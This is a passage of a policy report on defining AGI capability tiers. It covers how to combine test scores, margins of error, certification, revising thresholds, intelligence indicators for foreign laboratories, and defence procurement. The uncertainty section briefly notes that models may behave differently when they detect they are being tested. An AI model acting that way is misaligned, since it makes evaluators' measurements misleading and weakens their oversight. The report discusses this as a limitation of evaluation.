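| Count: at least three of the five must reach the cut-off | Three scores are 80 or more | 4 |

Under the minimum rule, the ministry would place a system that is superb at hacking but bad at deception in the same tier as the weakest chatbots. *From Checklists to Clusters* uses this rule to guard against narrow training, and the rule does so if developers want a high tier. If a high tier brings restrictions, developers have a reason to avoid it, and they could stay in Tier 1 by leaving one skill weak.

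The average rule lets strong scores make up for weak ones. A model that scored 70 on everything would also be in Tier 3, although it would be much less useful to a hacker. The result also depends on how officials convert different kinds of measurements to a common scale. A time horizon of 11.3 hours scores 11 if each hour up to 100 counts as one point, but 53 on a logarithmic scale where one hour scores 0 and 100 hours scores 100. That difference changes an average of five dimensions by about eight points.

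Under the count rule, a trivial difference in one score can change a system's tier. If the invented model had scored 79 for biological weapons work, it would have dropped to Tier 3, while a perfect score for cyber operations would have changed nothing. Overlapping dimensions make this worse because a single improvement may count twice. Better programming, for example, probably helps with both cyber operations and AI research.

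The number of passes required is a policy choice as important as the cut-offs. If the ministry required four passes, the model would be in Tier 3, and if it required all five, the count rule would be the same as the minimum rule. If it required only one, a single dangerous skill would be enough for Tier 4. This last rule suits a ministry deciding how to guard a model, but it will produce more false alarms because one faulty test can put a model in Tier 4.

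*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* offers a family of formulas that lie between the average and the minimum. For n scores, written s₁ to sₙ, the combined score is

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, weak scores pull the result down more. At 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root. At −1, it becomes the harmonic mean. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

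The paper applies these formulas to the ten domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5. The ordinary average is 58 percent, one point above their published total. The geometric mean is 16 percent and the harmonic mean is zero. The paper's preferred measure, which averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, gives 24 percent.

The 16 percent figure depends heavily on how the paper handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, and a single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so the paper replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Replacing them with one percentage point instead would raise the geometric mean to about 39 percent. A government that adopted such a formula could therefore move a model up a tier by changing a constant that few ministers would know about.

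Penalising severe weaknesses makes some sense, but no formula can determine whether a weakness matters for a particular purpose. The ministry would do better to keep a separate tier for each dimension, tie its safeguards to those tiers, and use an overall tier only as a summary.

### Uncertainty and the decision

A score near a cut-off may be on the wrong side by chance. For a test in which each answer is right or wrong, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

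1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions.

Suppose the ministry has 200 questions. The international guide suggests, as a rule of thumb, that testers use 70 to 80 percent of them to adjust prompts and settings and keep the rest unseen for the final test. This prevents the testers from tuning the model to the questions that decide its score, but it leaves only about 50 for the final test. If a model answers 80 percent of 50 questions correctly, its score has an interval of about 69 to 91 percent, so the ministry couldn't confidently place it on either side of a cut-off at 75. To reduce the margin to three points, the ministry would need about 680 final questions. The guide adds that testers with a very large set don't need to use as large a share of it for tuning.

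The margin also depends on what the score is meant to describe. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed test from accuracy on similar questions. If a tier describes a general ability, officials need the second figure, which is usually less certain because the test contains only some of the questions testers could have asked.

An average score can also conceal inconsistency. A model that always solves the same 80 questions out of 100 has the same average accuracy as one with an 80 percent chance of solving each question on any attempt. A benefits office could learn which cases to keep away from the first model, but it would have to check everything the second one did. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who had measured the reliability of 14 frontier models, argues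 that accuracy alone is not enough. The ministry should report both accuracy and reliability.

When an interval includes the cut-off, the ministry needs a rule for choosing the tier. It could place a model in the higher tier unless the evidence rules that out, as OpenAI did when it treated Astra as a possible Critical model, or it could require evidence that the model has reached the cut-off. Under the first rule, GPT-5.6 Sol would enter the 40-hour tier even if cheating counted as failure, because the upper end of that interval just reaches the cut-off. The second rule would keep Sol out of the tier under both treatments of cheating for which METR published an interval.

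The cautious rule makes sense for safeguards. For procurement, the agency should ask for proof, since a supplier shouldn't benefit from a vague test. In either case, the ministry could mark the placement as provisional and set a date to retest the system.

A confidence interval doesn't cover every source of error. Models may behave differently when they detect a test, so even a precise score can misrepresent what they will do in normal use.

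### Checking the scheme itself

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* sets out a method for judging whether a definition of AGI could settle a public dispute. The method has five criteria, each marked low, partial or high, and a separate audit of who controls the definition. The audit is not marked because, according to the paper, grading independence would suggest more precision than the evidence supports. The table applies the criteria and the audit to the invented ministry's scheme, using the count rule.

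| Criterion | What a high mark requires | The invented scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Testability | A test whose result others could reproduce | Partial: it has cut-offs and a rule for combining them, but no named tests or harness |
| Generality | Breadth across different fields, fixed in advance, or success in unfamiliar conditions | Partial: the dimensions are fixed, but they all concern security and three are enough |
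| Autonomy | A clear statement of whether the system must act alone | Partial: it grades independent work but doesn't limit human help |
| Reference standard | A precise group of people or other standard for comparison | Low: nobody has said what a score of 80 means |
| Stability over time | Numbered versions, and changes that apply only to later tests | Low: officials could change the cut-offs after seeing a result |
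| Governance audit | No mark; records the author, interests, certifier, outside checks and appeals, and who can revise it | The ministry controls everything, and developers have no appeal |

Most of these faults are easy to fix. The ministry could name its tests, state how much help a person may give the system, and tie a score of 80 to the performance of a reference group, such as professional security testers with five years' experience.

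The ministry should, however, leave the partial mark for generality as it is and call its ladder a security ladder, because a ladder for security risks doesn't have to cover music or geometry. The paper's criteria are for deciding publicly whether a system is AGI, and the paper accepts that a definition meant to trigger early protection would rationally tolerate more false alarms.

One researcher wrote the criteria, chose the definitions and assigned the marks, and nobody has yet checked whether other assessors would agree. The criteria are still useful as a list of questions for officials to answer before the first model arrives.

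### Who should certify the result

Developers can test a model earlier than anyone else and know how to get the best from it, but they also gain or lose money from the verdict. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* traces this problem through OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. Under the terms in force from 2019, OpenAI apparently had the power to decide whether it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration. A verified declaration would end some of Microsoft's exclusive rights. In April 2026 they changed the terms again, so that the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones. The public documents don't explain why.

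The two companies could renegotiate when the definition became inconvenient. A government that had copied it into a regulation would have had no say in the renegotiation, and might have been left enforcing a trigger that the companies had largely abandoned.

Outside auditors have less to gain from a particular result, but they rely on developers for access. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and let it read the model's raw reasoning, under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, and that it understood the review to concern confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private material, and METR warns readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. A law could largely solve this by letting auditors report everything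 to the ministry and publish their conclusions without the developer's consent.

A government institute can use classified knowledge of threats and keep its test questions secret. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests general abilities such as software engineering and mathematics, and coordinates national security assessments in cyber, chemical and biological fields (NIST, 2026). A new NIST programme tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. It will begin with large models that process both images and text, so it isn't yet a test for AGI tiers.

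Moving certification from a company to a government body can replace one conflict of interest with another. A ministry that promotes its country's AI industry may be reluctant to place a national champion in a restricted tier, or eager to announce that the champion has overtaken a foreign rival.

The work is probably best divided. The developer could supply the model and its own results, the institute could run secret tests and assign the tier, and an auditor could check the institute's work. Developers should be able to appeal, but safeguards should stay in force during the appeal.

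Many governments can't afford an institute that tests frontier models. They could adopt another country's tiers but keep a small technical staff able to dispute a system's placement or decline a revision to the tiers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* calls this position a "contesting taker" and argues that it requires far less than building an AI industry.

### Changing the tests without moving the goalposts

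Tests become outdated, so a scheme that never changed would soon be useless. But if officials can raise a threshold whenever a model reaches it, developers and the public will stop trusting the tiers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rated five kinds of AGI definition, and none received a high rating for stability over time.

The paper uses the ARC-AGI benchmarks to show why. Their designers numbered the second version, explained it publicly and applied it only to later tests. But it was much harder than the first, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. If a ministry had set its threshold at 80 percent on the first version, keeping 80 percent on the second would raise the standard.

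Examination boards deal with this by having some candidates take both papers. A ministry could likewise run several models on the old and new tests. If models that score about 80 percent on the old test score about 55 percent on the new one, it can set the new cut-off at 55 and keep roughly the same standard. It has to do this before every leading model scores 99 percent on the old test, because their results would then no longer show which new score corresponds to 80.

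A government may sometimes want to change the standard itself, perhaps because attackers have found a way to do more damage with weaker models. It should announce this as a change of policy, give its reasons and apply the new threshold only to later assessments. Existing models could keep their tier until a stated date, when the institute would retest them. The old results should remain available under their version number, so that a planner can tell whether a model moved up a tier because it improved or because officials lowered the threshold.

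A model may also need another assessment even when the test hasn't changed. OpenAI nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games by changing two settings, with no new training. If a tier depends on what a model can do in the best available harness, a better harness can make the placement out of date. The ministry could set a fixed expiry date for each placement, such as six months after the test, and require developers to report major changes to the harness or tools before then.

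## Using tiers to direct intelligence collection

A government can require a domestic developer to submit its models for testing and report changes to its harness. A foreign laboratory has no reason to do either, so an intelligence agency has to infer what the laboratory has built. Collecting information about foreign AGI work differs from using AI to collect information, such as by translating intercepted messages, although officials often discuss the two together.

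In a July 2025 interview with The Washington Times (2025), Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, described in some detail how AI helps CIA staff digest large volumes of information, translate faster and plan operations, but he was vaguer about foreign AGI. He said it could be "a true game changer, if it emerges", that its timing was "still unclear", and that the agency was looking broadly at the ways of reaching it. A main aim was to prevent a technological surprise. Ellis also conceded that US intelligence agencies had historically not monitored technological and economic targets well enough. He did not mention tiers. The article defines AGI as performance at least equal to people's in all cognitive domains, but that definition seems to be the newspaper's own.

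### From a tier to a collection requirement

Intelligence Community Directive 204, which is public, sets out how US agencies decide what intelligence to collect. The president approves a list of topics, officials rank countries and groups under each topic, and agencies use the rankings to assign collectors and analysts. A topic such as "Chinese progress toward AGI" would be too vague to guide a collector, who would not know whether to report a new chatbot, a chip order or a minister's speech.

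A tier can turn a topic into a question that agencies can answer. Suppose a government defines a hypothetical Tier 3 as any system that can complete, without help, most of the AI engineering tasks that take a skilled researcher a week. The collection requirement (the formal question agencies must answer) might then be "Does this laboratory have a Tier 3 system, and if so, since when?" The requirement should also cite the version of the tier definition.

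The work then goes through several steps:

1. Analysts break the question into indicators, which are things somebody could observe and which would be more likely if the laboratory had reached the tier.
2. Managers task each indicator to the people best placed to see it, such as satellite operators, case officers who run human sources, or staff who read technical papers.
3. Analysts combine the reports into an assessment that states how likely it is that the laboratory has reached the tier and how good the evidence is.
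4. If the likelihood passes a level agreed in advance, the agency warns the planners.

The first step is the hardest, because no collector can run the official test on a foreign laboratory's secret model. The people who define a tier should therefore also list indicators for it.

### Indicators for one tier

The most detailed public list of things to watch comes from a proposal to add an assessment of China's progress toward AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on China's military. The proposal was one of 20 provisions for the next defence bill that With Honor Action (2026), an American advocacy group, asked allied senators and members of the Senate Armed Services Committee to consider on 27 March 2026.

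The assessment would identify the organisations, researchers, data centres and energy projects that matter most to this progress. It would also cover Chinese efforts to acquire advanced chips, research findings and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Pentagon would have to consider whether large increases in energy use could reveal AGI development. It would also have to describe the "efficacy and limitations" of its methods for detecting advanced AI projects.

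The request for limitations is valuable because the laboratory may reach the tier without the indicator appearing, or the indicator may appear for some other reason. The table gives examples of both for the invented Tier 3.

| Indicator | How an agency might see it | What it could miss | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large new computing cluster | Satellite images, building permits, chip shipments | A laboratory that rents computers abroad or spreads the work over many small sites | More customers for existing models |
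| A jump in electricity use | Grid data, new substations, heat from cooling equipment | A laboratory with its own generators, or one that needs less computation than expected | Other industry on the same grid |
| Senior researchers stop publishing | Journals, conference programmes | A laboratory that never published much, or still releases minor papers as cover | Commercial secrecy |
| More frequent model releases with fewer engineers hired | Job advertisements, professional networking sites | A laboratory that keeps its engineers to supervise the AI | Budget cuts, or engineers lent by a parent company |
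| Rapid improvement in released models | Direct testing | A laboratory that keeps its best model private | Copying from a foreign model |
| Staff describe AI doing a week's work alone | Human sources, intercepted messages | A project known to only a few people | Boasting to investors or superiors |

The hiring indicator and the staff accounts bear most directly on what defines Tier 3. The first two indicators are easier to observe, but they show only that the laboratory had the resources to try, since a data centre uses about the same power however well the model trained in it performs.

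An AI system entering a tier is harder to detect than a nuclear test because it causes no tremor. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) notes that a seismic station in Kazakhstan picked up a Chinese nuclear test on 22 June 2020, although China had taken steps to avoid detection.

The same report suggests a way to improve the indicators. The committee wants intelligence agencies to assess whether they can use American companies' hypersonic test flights to calibrate sensors and develop warning systems for foreign missiles. An agency could similarly ask domestic AI developers when their models reached Tier 3, then check what an outsider could have seen in the preceding months. It would have only a few cases to study, and a Chinese laboratory might behave differently. But the agency would at least learn whether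 American laboratories had cut their hiring or stopped publishing before they reached the tier.

### How much one indicator should change the estimate

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Before looking at new evidence, analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that a foreign laboratory has reached Tier 3. This starting estimate is called the prior. Satellite images then show a large new computing cluster. The analysts believe they would see such a cluster 60 percent of the time if the laboratory had reached the tier, and 20 percent of the time if it had not. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

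(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.12 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 43%.

Of 100 such laboratories, 20 would have reached the tier, and 12 of those would have a visible cluster. Of the 80 that had not reached it, 16 would also have a visible cluster. So 12 of the 28 laboratories with clusters would have reached the tier, or about 43 percent. Seeing a cluster more than doubles the probability that a laboratory has reached Tier 3, from 20 percent, but it still probably hasn't.

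The result depends heavily on the prior. The same satellite images would give about 14 percent with a prior of 5 percent, and 75 percent with a prior of 50 percent. Two analysts who agree completely about the images could therefore reach opposite conclusions, so an assessment should state its prior and the reasons for it.

Failing to find a cluster after a proper search is also evidence. In this example, it would lower the probability from 20 to about 11 percent. If no satellite has photographed the likely sites, the estimate should stay at 20 percent.

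A laboratory that knows what analysts look for can weaken an indicator. If a laboratory that had reached the tier hid its cluster so well that the agency would see it only 30 percent of the time, a sighting would raise the estimate to about 27 percent instead of 43. The government therefore has good reason to keep the list of indicators secret even if it publishes the tier.

### Three reports of the same data centre

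The easiest mistake to make is repeating the calculation for every new report. Suppose a trade source says the laboratory has bought thousands of chips, and grid data then show a jump in its electricity use. Repeating the calculation would raise the probability from 43 percent to 69 and then to 87, which would be correct only if each new indicator were independent of the others and as strong as the first.

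But all three reports probably describe the same data centre. A new cluster needs chips and electricity whether or not the laboratory has reached Tier 3, so once analysts know about the cluster, the other reports should hardly change the estimate. They make it more certain that the cluster exists, but analysts had already assumed that in their calculation.

Analysts can correct for this by asking how likely the second indicator is *given the first*. Suppose that, among laboratories with a visible cluster, a report of a large chip purchase turns up for 90 percent of those that have reached the tier and 80 percent of those that have not. The report would then raise the estimate from 43 percent to only about 46 percent.

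The danger is greater when different agencies supply the reports, since agreement between a satellite, a human source and a power company looks like strong confirmation. Reports from human sources can also share a common cause. Three people may say that a laboratory has automated its research because they all heard the same boast from its chief executive. Before combining reports, an analyst should try to trace each one back to the event or person it came from.

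New evidence about a model's tier is more useful when it doesn't rely on the same indicator as earlier evidence. A leaked internal test of the model would be largely independent of the size of the data centre, so it might justify a much bigger change in the estimate.

### From an estimate to a warning

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the standards for how American analysts report such estimates. It defines "very unlikely" as a probability of 5 to 20 percent, "unlikely" as 20 to 45, "roughly even chance" as 45 to 55, "likely" as 55 to 80 and "very likely" as 80 to 95. At 43 percent, analysts would write that the laboratory is unlikely to have a Tier 3 system. If they had wrongly treated the three reports as independent, they would have written "very likely".

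The directive separates likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning, and tells analysts not to put both in one sentence. For the invented laboratory, an assessment might read:

> The laboratory is unlikely to have a Tier 3 system (version 2.1). Confidence in this judgement is low because the evidence concerns the laboratory's computing power and nobody has seen the results of its internal tests.

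Analysts must also distinguish information from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. Where appropriate, they should identify indicators that would change their judgement. Section 603 of the Senate's intelligence bill for the 2027 fiscal year would write the directive into law. The director of national intelligence, who oversees the agencies, can currently revise it without Congress.

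An event described as unlikely can still justify a warning. Suppose missing a Tier 3 system would do the government twice as much harm as reacting to a false alarm. If p is the probability that the system exists, the expected harm is 2p without a warning and 1 − p with one. A warning is the better choice whenever p is above one third, and 43 percent is well above that. If missing a system would do four times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 20 percent.

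The planner should set this cost ratio, because it depends on what the government would do after a warning. If the government would only order a quiet review, a false alarm does little harm, so the agency can tolerate many of them. If a warning would lead to a public crisis with China, a false alarm could do great harm. The agency could issue an early notice at a low probability and a formal warning at a higher one, as long as readers can easily tell the two apart.

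### Models the government can test itself

Much of this guesswork is unnecessary for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. A government can run the model on its own computers, where the developer can't see the questions, try it in several harnesses and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Officials can therefore assign it a tier much as they would a domestic model.

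The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation did this kind of testing in September 2025, when it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. The best American model did better on almost every benchmark, and the gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks. Developers in both countries have since released stronger models, so the measured gap is out of date.

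Such comparisons are easier for planners to use if the testers express the gap in time. They find when a domestic model first achieved the score that the foreign model gets now. If that was eight months ago, the foreign model is eight months behind on that test. The gap may be different on another test, and it becomes meaningless once the test is saturated. The testers also need to put equal effort into eliciting each model's abilities. An institute that has worked with American developers for years may know how to get better results from their models, which would make the foreign model look further behind than it is.

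Some foreign models are available only through the developer's online service. A government can test these too, but the developer may see the questions, block the account or quietly replace the model during the test. Questions about weapons could also reveal what the government is worried about, so testers should be wary of sending their best secret questions.

Tests of a laboratory's released models give only a minimum for the capability of its unreleased ones. A laboratory that publishes a Tier 2 model has reached at least Tier 2, and analysts can use this to set their prior for Tier 3. The delay before release may be long enough to matter. OpenAI announced Astra's hacking ability almost four weeks before releasing the model, so a foreign agency that waited to test the public version would have been weeks behind the announcement.

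Test scores also don't show how a laboratory built its model. A company can train its model on the answers of a better one, and may then score well without being able to make further progress alone. This matters for the invented Tier 3, which is meant to identify laboratories whose AI can do AI research. American developers may notice foreign customers extracting answers on a large scale, and the Senate Intelligence Committee wants counterintelligence officials to set up a system for exchanging such information with the developers. The companies would take part voluntarily, so reports would depend partly on their willingness to admit that somebody had copied their work.

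### What Congress has asked for

Congress has already told the steering committee created by section 1535 to assess adversaries' pursuit of AGI. Several proposals would go further. The paragraph requesting tiers in Harrigan's amendment is almost the same as one that With Honor Action had already sent senators in March.

Both versions would also set up a group of analysts in the Pentagon's AI office to monitor progress toward AGI in China and other rival countries. The group would get reports from the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. It would write classified assessments at least once a year and keep a database of Chinese military AI programmes, their key staff, the supplies they depend on and when they might achieve new capabilities.

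Neither version requires this group to use the tiers. The Pentagon could define the tiers carefully while its analysts continued to describe Chinese systems in their own terms. Adding a sentence to the law that requires each assessment to give a tier and a likelihood would fix this.

A second weakness is that the same group would assess the threat, judge whether American technology controls are working, and recommend countermeasures. Analysts who have recommended a countermeasure may find it hard to report later that the threat was smaller than they thought. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by having someone outside the group check each placement.

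The proposal for the annual China report defines AGI as a system that performs at or above human level in "most cognitive tasks of economic value". The defence secretary, after consulting the director of national intelligence, can also designate a system as AGI because it could substantially alter the strategic balance between the United States and China.

The second route would let the Pentagon report on a dangerous system that was bad at office work, such as a model that excelled only at hacking. But it makes the assessment partly circular, since agencies would have to measure progress toward a threshold that the secretary can set after seeing the evidence. The secretary could declare that China had reached AGI to get a bigger budget, or decline to do so to avoid alarm. With a separate cyber tier, analysts could identify the hacking model without calling it AGI, and they would know the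 threshold in advance.

Other proposals do not use the term AGI. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*, Moolenaar (2025) asked the Pentagon to study China's pursuit of "advanced artificial intelligence". In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Moylan (2026) proposed a report from the commerce secretary on China's advanced AI capabilities, repeated every year for three years. A bill described in FDD Action's *H.R. 6275, China AI Power Report Act* (2025) would also require an annual assessment by the Commerce Department, intended to keep American export controls effective.

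Commerce officials know a lot about chips and supply chains, so their reports could provide several of the indicators in the table. But a report designed to improve export controls will probably focus on what hardware China can buy or make, and may include less about what Chinese models can do with it.

### The 2027 intelligence bills

Congress sets policy for the intelligence agencies each year through an intelligence authorisation bill, so the bill is an obvious place to ask for collection on foreign AGI. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has 11 sections on AI, but the committee's summary of the bill's sections does not mention AGI. Several of these 11 sections cover the agencies' use of AI, for example by requiring labels on AI output that informs lethal targeting.

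Two sections deal more directly with foreign AI, but neither requires an assessment of how capable foreign laboratories' unreleased systems are. Section 708 requires research into what could go wrong when an adversary's AI system interacts with the agencies' own, and mentions the accelerating development of AI by foreign nations as a source of vulnerabilities. Section 709 requires an intelligence assessment at least 90 days before the commerce secretary licenses an export of AI technology.

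The House committee approved its own version on 20 July 2026. Its chairman, Rick Crawford, said in a House Intelligence Committee statement (2026) that the bill had "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race". The AI provisions, however, are mostly about using AI to collect information. According to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*, they would mainly pay for wider access to frontier models for collection and cyber operations, appoint a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, and expand the NSA's AI security centre.

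The House committee usually writes and debates most of its bill behind closed doors, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The Senate bill has a classified annex. Either committee may have secretly requested collection on AGI, so the lack of a public request is only weak evidence that neither did.

The Senate committee's report contains a good model for such a request, though on a different subject. It directs the director of national intelligence to assess how well the agencies can collect intelligence on China's plans for cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon. The director must also submit a plan to add staff and collection capabilities, with the cost for each of the next five years. A similar request about Tier 3 systems would show Congress which indicators the agencies can see now and what it would cost to see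 the others.

### If China is aiming at something else

American officials often describe a race with China to AGI, and Ellis spoke of a race to build, protect and govern AI faster. The word "race" suggests that both countries have the same goal. The Washington Times reports that China is working on large language models, as American companies are. It also reports that China is working on brain-computer interfaces, which link the brain's electrical signals to computers, and on putting powerful AI into robots. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described a pilot programme in Wuhan that is meant to spread across China.

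Most of this work would not count on a ladder that tests only software. If a Chinese laboratory aimed to build useful factory robots, its low score on the American ladder might look like failure, and collectors who followed the ladder closely might not report the robots at all. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 surprised American companies even though it built the same kind of model as they did. Success with a different kind of system seems at least as likely to come as a surprise.

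Translation adds to the problem because the usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, which includes today's chatbots. A local official who promises to develop it may plan to try to build superhuman machines or to put chatbots in government offices. Analysts should keep the original wording and check what the money pays for.

Collection requirements should therefore describe specific abilities rather than ask whether China has "AGI". Agencies should also ask, independently of the tiers, what Chinese laboratories and officials are trying to build and how they measure success. The answers might show that the tiers need another dimension, such as skill at physical work.

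### "High" and "Low" AGI

*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) proposes dividing AGI by who builds it and for what purpose. Low AGI is a commercial product for the public, shaped by customers, regulators and quarterly earnings. High AGI is a secret state system for military, intelligence and other strategic purposes. The terms come from the study of international relations, where "high politics" concerns national survival and "low politics" concerns matters such as trade.

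The labels are unsuitable as tiers because they don't measure capability. If an army downloaded a commercial model and ran it on a secret network, the model could move from Low to High without becoming more capable. A weak system built by a defence ministry would be rated High even if a company's far stronger system were rated Low. Readers could easily assume that the labels do measure capability, especially since OpenAI uses "High" for a level of dangerous capability.

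The distinction could also misdirect collection. Max expects state systems to lean toward predictable, closed, modular designs and commercial ones to be more open-ended. An agency looking for secret military projects of this kind might pay too little attention to private companies, where new capabilities are likely to appear first. Max accepts that state programmes absorb commercial advances through staff moves, reverse-engineering and espionage, so the boundary between the two categories is easy to cross.

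An intelligence officer would still want to know who owns a system and what it is used for, such as whether a Tier 3 system is writing software for customers or planning cyber attacks for an army. The officer can record ownership and purpose separately from the tier. If a military unit took over a company's model, the tier would stay the same, but the record would show the change of control, which could trigger a separate warning.

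## Writing tiers into procurement

An agency that buys a model can require the seller to provide much of what an intelligence officer has to guess, including test results and notice of changes. Suppose a military depot wants an AI system to read mechanics' repair reports and prepare orders for spare parts. The purchase goes through six steps, and a tier could serve a different purpose at each.

The depot first writes a requirement that describes the work and the standard it has to meet. The requirement could set a minimum tier, such as Tier 2 (independent work) on a hypothetical four-tier scale. This would rule out clearly inadequate products without the depot having to define general competence. But setting the minimum too high wastes money, because a Tier 4 model may cost ten times as much and be no better at ordering brake pads.

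The contracting officer then does market research to find out what suppliers sell. A public list of tier placements would help the officer draw up a shortlist faster and see whether the minimum tier leaves enough competition. If only one company has a model in the required tier, the officer has to lower the minimum or justify buying without competition.

In the testing step, bidders try the job on the depot's past reports. The general tier matters little at this stage, but a tier for a dangerous skill could trigger extra tests. A model that is good at hacking might need a trial on an isolated copy of the depot's network, to see how it responds to a locked file.

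When it awards the contract, the depot weighs price against performance in the trial. A tier should probably count only as a pass or a fail here. If higher tiers earned extra points, the depot could end up paying for abilities it doesn't need, such as skill in chemistry.

Before the system goes live, a senior official has to accept the security risk in writing. US agencies call this an authorisation to operate. The official could use the model's tier to decide who may use the system and with which tools. If the model is in a high cyber tier, for example, the official might allow only trained staff to have it run code, and give clerks a version that can only fill in order forms.

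Finally, the supplier updates the model. If the update moves it to a higher tier on any dimension, the depot might have to repeat the tests and renew the authorisation.

### The Pentagon's assessment levels

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) already requires the defence secretary to form a team from across the Pentagon, led by its chief AI officer, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, documentation, security requirements and time periods for validating models. It must also explain how the Pentagon can use other agencies' assessments, so a tier assigned by NIST's testing centre could in principle be used throughout the department.

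| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The secretary sets up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | The secretary names "functional leads", organisations responsible for AI in particular fields |
| 1 June 2027 | The team finishes the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | The secretary finishes assessing all major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | The team ends and a successor takes over its duties |

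The law also requires the team to identify "assessment levels" for models. These are the closest thing to tiers in section 1533, but they depend on the risk of the intended use, and nothing in the section grades general capability. The same model might get a light check for drafting newsletters and a heavy one for planning supply convoys.

Basing the level on a model's approved use is right for most purchases, since the harm from a bad parts order depends on the part and the vehicle. But it could miss what staff or intruders might do with the model outside that use. A model the department bought for newsletters may also be able to write malicious software. The team could set one level for the use and another for the model's dangerous capabilities, then apply the stricter of the two.

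The definition of a "major" system leaves another gap. To qualify, a system must have at least 500 users a year, support military operations or the department's other functions, and be tied to an information system sensitive enough for a breach to do serious harm. The most capable model in the world would fall outside the compulsory assessment if only 40 war planners used it, while a simple personnel chatbot with 20,000 users might fall inside. Congress or the department could close the gap by adding any system above a certain tier, however few people use it.

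The steering committee created by section 1535 has to report four months before the framework is due, so the team could use any definitions in that report, though section 1533 does not require it to.

### What remains of the intelligence agencies' rules

Intelligence agencies had their own instructions on buying models. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024), which government lawyers wrote, deals mainly with privacy. It applies to foundation models, which are AI systems that are trained on broad data and have many uses.

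Under the guidance, an agency "acquires" a model when it hosts or accesses it in a way that the general public can't, such as by putting it on a government server or negotiating special terms for access. An analyst who uses a public chatbot on the ordinary terms has not acquired it. Before acquiring a model, the agency should review the purpose, the intended uses and, where practicable, the training data. It should go ahead only if the model's value outweighs any risks the agency can't reduce.

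Acquiring a model does not generally count as collecting the information about Americans in its training data. That could change if the acquiring agency had the ability, authority and intention to extract the original data.

The guidance also distinguishes modifying a model, which changes its weights, from augmenting it by connecting it to data or tools. It treats both mainly as questions of how the agency handles personal information. Under a tier scheme, augmentation could also change a system's tier.

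Its closest equivalent to a capability tier is the "frontier model", defined as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments. The standard is relative and sets no minimum score, so a model can lose frontier status because others improve. The status has little effect, because the same acquisition rules apply to other foundation models.

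The guidance accompanied the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, which President Biden issued in October 2024. The memorandum directed the government's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to develop or recommend benchmarks for science, mathematics, programming and general reasoning. These benchmarks would have measured general capability, but the memorandum included no instruction to divide the results into levels. It also set up a working group to recommend changes to procurement rules, including objective measures of safety and more weight for a supplier's technical ability. The institute was to test models for dangers, and each agency was to judge whether a model suited its own work.

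The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, rescinds Biden's memorandum and its "associated guidance". It does not name the interim guidance, but that has probably lapsed too. The lawyers wrote the interim guidance to accompany Biden's memorandum and tied its six-monthly reviews to that memorandum. Some doubt remains because the guidance also interpreted older privacy rules that Trump's memorandum does not rescind, and agency lawyers may still read those rules the same way.

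Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until 3 October 2026 to revise their procurement so that they can quickly adopt "the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". It doesn't define "most advanced" and contains no tiers. One of its aims is to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Tiers could measure that gap, which would be one tier if the public could use a Tier 4 model while analysts had only Tier 3.

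The memorandum also calls for standard testing methods, but the agencies need to publish them only "where appropriate". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects the memorandum's general policies to become contract requirements. Tiers might last longer in a statute, because a new president could not rescind it by memorandum. According to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026), section 6603 of the defence act establishes testing standards and benchmarks for public models that intelligence agencies host in classified environments.

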